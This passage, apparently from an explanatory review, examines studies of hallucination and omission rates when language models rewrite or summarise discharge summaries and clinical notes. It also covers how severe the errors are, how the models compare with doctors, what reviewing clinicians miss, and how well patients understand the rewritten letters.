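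One of the four hallucinations gave chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital, although the original never mentioned it. This was the only one that raised a safety concern. Another described an infection with no basis in the original. A third said that the patient's dizziness had improved, and for the fourth, the reviewer reported wrong abbreviations and laboratory values.

An example from the "something else" group is harder to classify. GPT-4 wrote that the hospital had given "water pills for heart problems". The patient had only resumed their usual medicines, but the reviewer thought the phrase might suggest a flare-up of heart failure. The model had replaced precise terms with simple ones, as the prompt required, and a check for unsupported facts could easily miss this wording.

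The residents also checked for eight required elements, such as the diagnoses and the hospital course, and found all of them in 56 of the 100 reviews. In 17 of the 43 reviews that recorded a procedure, they judged the account of it incomplete. Zaretsky and colleagues attributed much of this to their own prompt, which favoured short sentences and a short document.

*Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for that explanation. GPT-4o simplified 20 German cardiology summaries in two ways. When it received the whole text at once, the median output was 382 words, and doctors agreed that it was complete in 78% of ratings. When it received one section at a time, the output grew to 866 words, three times the length of the original, and agreement that it was complete rose to 92%, though this rise narrowly missed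 statistical significance. Ratings of correctness did not improve with length (85% for the short version and 80% for the long one).

Zaretsky and colleagues worried less about omissions than about hallucinations, because patients can still find the missing information in the original summary. This only helps patients who can understand the original, and the summaries were rewritten because many can't. The patient in the invented example would have to notice "Repeat chest X-ray in 6 weeks" in a document written for doctors.

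The two residents who read the same summary agreed on whether it was completely correct only 48% of the time. If each had given the top rating to 54% of summaries at random, they would have agreed on 0.54² + 0.46² = 50% of them, so the real agreement was no better than chance. These figures imply that both residents found 14 of the 50 summaries completely correct, neither did for 10, and they split on the other 26. The 18 safety concerns could come from as few as 9 summaries (18%), if the residents always agreed, or as many as 18 (36%), if they never did.

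The study also included little of the riskiest kind of text, which tells patients what to do after leaving the hospital. NYU Langone puts this in separate discharge instructions, so the summaries contained few lines like the one about stopping lisinopril.

### Rates per sentence, per summary and per review

*The quality and safety of using generative AI*, a study from the Sydney Health Literacy Lab, tested patient instructions that GPT-3.5 wrote from 100 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. The researchers found that the model caused potentially harmful safety issues in 18% of cases, including hallucinations in 6% and new medications in 3%. These rates exclude harmless errors, whereas Hegselmann and colleagues, who also used MIMIC-IV, marked every unsupported detail.

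*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on summarising 100 emergency visits for other clinicians. The summaries had a reading grade of about 10. Two emergency doctors checked each one, using "hallucination" for information with no basis in the note and "inaccuracy" for information that the note contradicts. GPT-4 hallucinated in 42% of summaries, contradicted the note in 10% and left out something relevant in 47%. A third of its summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of GPT-3.5's.

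*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest rate. GPT-4 wrote notes for clinicians from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The transcripts had 49,590 sentences, and the doctors thought the model had left out 1,712 (3.45%) that it should have used.

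| Study | Model | Text | Readers | Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone | GPT-4 | Rewritten discharge summaries | Patients | Review | 4% | 24% |
| Sydney | GPT-3.5 | Discharge instructions | Patients | Set of instructions | 6%, potentially harmful only | – |
| UCSF | GPT-4 | Emergency summaries | Clinicians | Summary | 42% | 47% |
| UCSF | GPT-3.5 | Emergency summaries | Clinicians | Summary | 64% | 50% |
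| Mock consultations | GPT-4 | Consultation notes | Clinicians | Sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% of transcript sentences |

Like PLABA's expert ratings, which were also averages over sentences, a rate of 1.5% per sentence sounds reassuring, but a patient reads a whole document. If errors occur independently, the chance that 40 sentences contain at least one is

1 − 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

The notes from the mock consultations averaged 29 sentences, so 35% of them would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently. Errors tend to cluster, so fewer notes would be affected and some would contain several errors. The share can't exceed 42%, because 191 faulty sentences can affect at most 191 of the 450 notes.

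The same calculation narrows the gap with the emergency summaries, which had a median length of 235 words, or perhaps about 15 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination, about 20% of summaries that long would contain at least one. GPT-4's rate at UCSF was 42%, about twice as high, although the published percentages differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the data. Williams and colleagues used de-identified notes, which had blanks in place of personal details, and GPT-4 sometimes filled a blank with a guess such as "headache". These guesses accounted for 15 of its 48 hallucinations. Notes in everyday use would not have these blanks, so this type of error should mostly disappear.

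The teams also differed on what counts as a hallucination. The emergency doctors counted it as one when GPT-4 told patients to keep taking their medicines as prescribed and the note had no such instruction. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators accepted almost identical advice as harmless. Such advice usually is harmless, but it can be harmful to a patient whose doctor has just paused their lisinopril.

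The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments with very different prompts and procedures, most of them on the same 25 consultations. In one experiment, the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note. This produced 54 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. The version without this step produced 9.

Other changes worked better. The team added more detailed style instructions, told the model to record important negative findings and let it write "unknown" when the transcript didn't contain the answer. Between two versions of the prompt, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The drop in hallucinations could be due to chance because there were so few. The team also tested its prompts on the same consultations it had used to refine them, so the best results may not carry over to new consultations.

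### Grading the harm

An error count gives a wrong appointment date the same weight as a wrong diagnosis, so several teams also graded severity. In the mock consultations, an error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, which is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up most of the major errors. There were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, or about two major omissions in every three notes and one major hallucination in every five.

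Almost a third of the hallucinations were what the team calls negations, in which the note contradicts something the patient or doctor said. The reversed lisinopril instruction is the same kind of error. Negations appeared mostly in the plan, the part of a note that lists what other people should do next.

For the emergency summaries, a senior doctor scored each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average score was 0.57. Contradictions averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Many of the hallucinations were routine additions, such as a follow-up visit to the patient's own doctor or advice on when to come back, which helps explain their low score.

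Averages like these are a poor guide to safety, since hundreds of trivial errors can hide a serious one. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm. In the worst, the diagnosis was missing from the de-identified note, and GPT-4 wrote that the patient, who had a migraine, had vertigo "likely due to a stroke". The other two were omissions, one of the hospital's call to its emergency stroke team and one of a measurement of pressure inside the eye. Another summary reported a negative result as positive for an eye-movement test used to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem.

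A single doctor gave all these scores, judging what might happen to a patient rather than observing what did, and assuming that the reader was a clinician. An emergency doctor who reads that a patient with migraine had a stroke will probably check the record, but a patient who reads the same error at home may be terrified, or may tell other doctors that they had a stroke.

### Newer models and human-written summaries

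OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with stronger models, so the rates above are a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often a current model makes them. Studies published in 2026 used somewhat newer models. Two of them also compared the models with doctors, which the NYU Langone study did not do.

For the larger comparison, researchers in London used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has also superseded, to draft discharge summaries from patients' electronic records. Such summaries go to both family doctors and patients. Twelve doctors assessed summaries from 1,294 hospital stays, about half written by the model and half by clinicians, without knowing which were which. They would have signed off 92% of the model's summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the clinicians', according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge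 summaries*.

The model also did better on potential harm. In *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, Yesil (2026) reports that 26% of the model's clinical summaries scored 3 or higher for harm from missing or incorrect information, against 45% of the clinicians'. For the plan after discharge, the figures were 27% and 52%. The assessors worked from old records, so none of the model's drafts reached a patient.

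The comparison may be slightly unfair to the clinicians. The assessors checked every summary against the record, but the studies of discharge instructions showed that doctors often know things about a patient that nobody has written down. A correct statement could therefore look wrong, though this can't explain information missing from the clinicians' summaries. Perhaps overworked doctors often write poor discharge summaries, and a model with access to the record can do better on average. Even so, about a quarter of the model's summaries had a harm score of 3 or more.

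A smaller study at Stony Brook University in New York State tested GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model in December 2025, since overtaken. It covered 60 long hospital stays, where a summary may have to condense weeks of notes for the clinicians who take over. Spangler (2026) reports in *Study*, an article in the newspaper Newsday, that physicians preferred the model's version 95% of the time and found fewer relevant omissions in it, but no significant difference in potential harm. With only 60 cases, the study could have missed a modest difference in harm in either direction, and physicians could clearly prefer one text even if both were equally risky.

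Commercial tools inside hospital record systems seem to do worse, at least by one automatic measure. Researchers at Mount Sinai, another New York hospital group, evaluated a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic record systems, that summarises inpatient records. Epic's page *AI for Clinicians* describes such summaries as a way for clinicians to prepare for their patients. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content, and an automatic detector flagged 11.8% of the units as hallucinated, or about 7 of the 60 units in an average summary.

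Clinicians did not check these 40,452 units. The team had compared the detector with physicians on five summaries, where they agreed on 97% of 295 units. If every disagreement were a false alarm and false alarms were equally common elsewhere, the true rate would still be about 9%. But five summaries are too few to rely on, and a detector's results can depend heavily on its instructions. In earlier work on consultation notes, a detector with strict instructions flagged almost four times as much content as one that allowed for clinical inference.

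Yesil Science also criticises the tool for using only 5.8% of the available notes on average. This is less worrying than the tool's inconsistency, because the tool is supposed to highlight recent changes. When the researchers generated the same summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 38% of the time, so a doctor who has checked one version can't rely on that check for another.

Small models that a hospital can run on its own computers remain weaker. Researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid fine-tuned several of them, from the Llama 3.2, Salamandra, RigoChat-v2 and Medical-mT5 families, to rewrite medical reports for patients. They trained and tested the models on 50 reports, each with three plain-language versions written by experts in accessible writing. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) reports that all four families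 removed clinical details that patients need, invented or altered information, and wrote disjointed text, but it gives no error rates. The Madrid team has published its data, so other groups could test newer small models on the same reports.

*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, on writing patient-friendly discharge notes at a Swiss university hospital. Two clinicians reviewed the notes for 14 patients and mostly rated them between "dissatisfied" and "neutral". No model was consistently satisfactory. These models are no longer the best of their size.

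### What reviewing doctors miss

Nearly every team recommends that a clinician check the text before a patient sees it, and hospitals already do this. At Memorial Hermann, a hospital group in Houston, an Epic tool writes plain-language notes about test results, and clinicians can edit the drafts before they go to the patient (Memorial Hermann, 2026). The safety of these notes depends on how many errors the clinicians notice.

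*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 patients in a children's emergency department. Staff put together one group's discharge documents from standard templates, and an open model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's. The researchers were able to analyse 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 model drafts, so they clearly did read them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions that the model had made, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

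Twenty of these 44 errors stayed in the final documents, and 16 of those 20 were wrongly expanded abbreviations. Doctors probably missed them because a wrong expansion looks like a correct medical phrase and appears where they expect the term, whereas a doctor who has just seen the child will notice a symptom the child never had. Patients can't catch a wrong expansion either, because they don't know what the abbreviation meant. The researchers judged none of the 20 errors serious, but the sample was small and most children who go home from an emergency department are not very ill.

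This suggests that doctors and automatic checks miss different errors. Doctors are best at catching unsupported additions, which are also the main target of hallucination detectors. Software might be more useful if it targeted what doctors overlook, for example by expanding abbreviations from the hospital's own list. Many abbreviations have more than one meaning, so the software would still need to flag those for the doctor.

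Fluent text may also make reviewers less careful. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone, in which residents edited drafts of the hospital course, some written by a model and some by physicians. The residents changed a smaller share of the model's drafts, but *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. A hospital that judged drafts by how little editing they needed would have rated the model's higher.

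Clinicians may also be more trusting than the error rates justify. At Mount Sinai, 46% of those surveyed were comfortable relying on the record tool's summaries with little verification. If only half of the detector's flags were correct, a typical summary would still contain three or four errors. Yesil Science interprets the 46% as a sign of scepticism, because it is less than half.

Editing can also remove useful content. In a South Korean emergency department, six doctors wrote discharge notes by hand and later edited a model's drafts for the same cases. Other physicians rated the edited notes more complete than the handwritten ones (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5) but less complete than the unedited drafts (4.34), according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The differences are small, and a shorter note can be better, but they show that a doctor's edits don't always improve a draft.

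The most reassuring result comes from Stanford, where doctors used model-written hospital-course summaries in everyday care. The researchers concluded that such systems can be used "with minimal safety risk" (quoted in epocrates, 2026). However, their paper's title, *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries*, indicates that the results depend on physicians' reports, and physicians can only report the problems they notice. If they overlook wrong abbreviations as often as the emergency doctors did, few of those errors would appear in the results. A better test would compare the unedited draft, the final text and the record, as the emergency trial did.

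Careful checking also takes time, which these tools are supposed to save. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, eye doctors who edited a model's drafts finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner than those who wrote from scratch, but the confidence interval ranged from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. Editing the model's drafts of referral letters took longer than writing the letters from scratch.

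Even plenty of time may not be enough to check a summary reliably. The residents in the main NYU Langone study had the original beside them and their only task was to look for errors, yet they still disagreed about which summaries were completely correct. A doctor on a busy ward is unlikely to do better.

### What patients understood

Most of these studies asked doctors about the text and did not involve patients. A few others tested comprehension, usually with people who were not patients. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, gave adults four discharge notes, two as originally written and two rewritten in plain language by GPT-4. The average score on four multiple-choice questions was 1.2 points higher with the plain versions, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially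 improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*. The gains were largest for Black and Hispanic participants and for people who reported knowing little about health. But only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study, and those who dropped out were more often Black, one of the groups that gained most, and less often had a degree.

Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, ran two similar experiments in Italy with invented letters. Among 341 adults recruited online, readers of GPT-4's version had a median score of 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for readers of the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3 out of 6. GPT-4's version did not help readers find the date of the follow-up appointment, which is perhaps the detail a patient most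 needs to act on.

In the same experiments, readers understood far more from GPT-4's letter than from the original, but an Italian readability formula gave the two almost identical scores (48.6 and 49.9 respectively in the online group). The prompt had asked GPT-4 for clearer organisation and explicit explanations, which the formula doesn't measure.

A German study, *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026), put more demanding questions to 48 people who play patients in medical students' training. Each read a doctor's letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and explained in their own words what the patient needed to know. Two clinicians checked the answers against a list of safety-related points. Participants fully reported 45.7% of the points after reading GPT-4's version and 38.5% after the doctor's.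 For medicines, the figures were 66.9% and 50.8%. Participants could look back at the letter while answering, but they still missed 24.3% of the points altogether with GPT-4's version.

The overall gain is probably too high. GPT-4 had left 5 of the 72 points out of its letters, and the team excluded those points from the results for both versions. Nobody could have learned them from GPT-4's letters. Counting them as missed would lower the 45.7% to

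45.7% × 67 ÷ 72 ≈ 42.5%

A comparison that ignores omissions makes a rewritten text look better than it is. If readers of the doctors' letters would have reported the five omitted points as often as the others, the rewritten text's advantage shrinks from about 7 percentage points to 4.

These experiments also provide little evidence about hallucinations. Bert and colleagues had two doctors check their letters beforehand, and both found nothing invented. The experiments therefore measure how much an accurate plain version helps. Neither they nor the studies of error rates measure how readers interpret errors. A clearer letter could even increase the harm from a reversed instruction, because more patients would understand and follow it.

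Replacing the readers with another model would make such tests cheaper, but it doesn't work well yet. *AI Personas Fail to Predict Real Patient Confusion* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions about discharge summaries while playing patients of different backgrounds. The models chose "I don't know" much less often than 99 real people did, and were worst at imitating people with little education. A hospital that tested its letters this way would underestimate how many patients the letters confuse.

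The children's emergency trial is the only one of these studies that tested real families after a real visit. At follow-up, the researchers compared families' understanding with the record. The model's drafts made no difference (−0.01, 95% CI −0.12 to 0.10). The comparison families had received documents made from standard templates, not a specialist's notes, so there was less room for improvement than in the experiments with difficult letters. None of the studies recorded whether patients took the right medicines, kept their appointments or had to go back to hospital.
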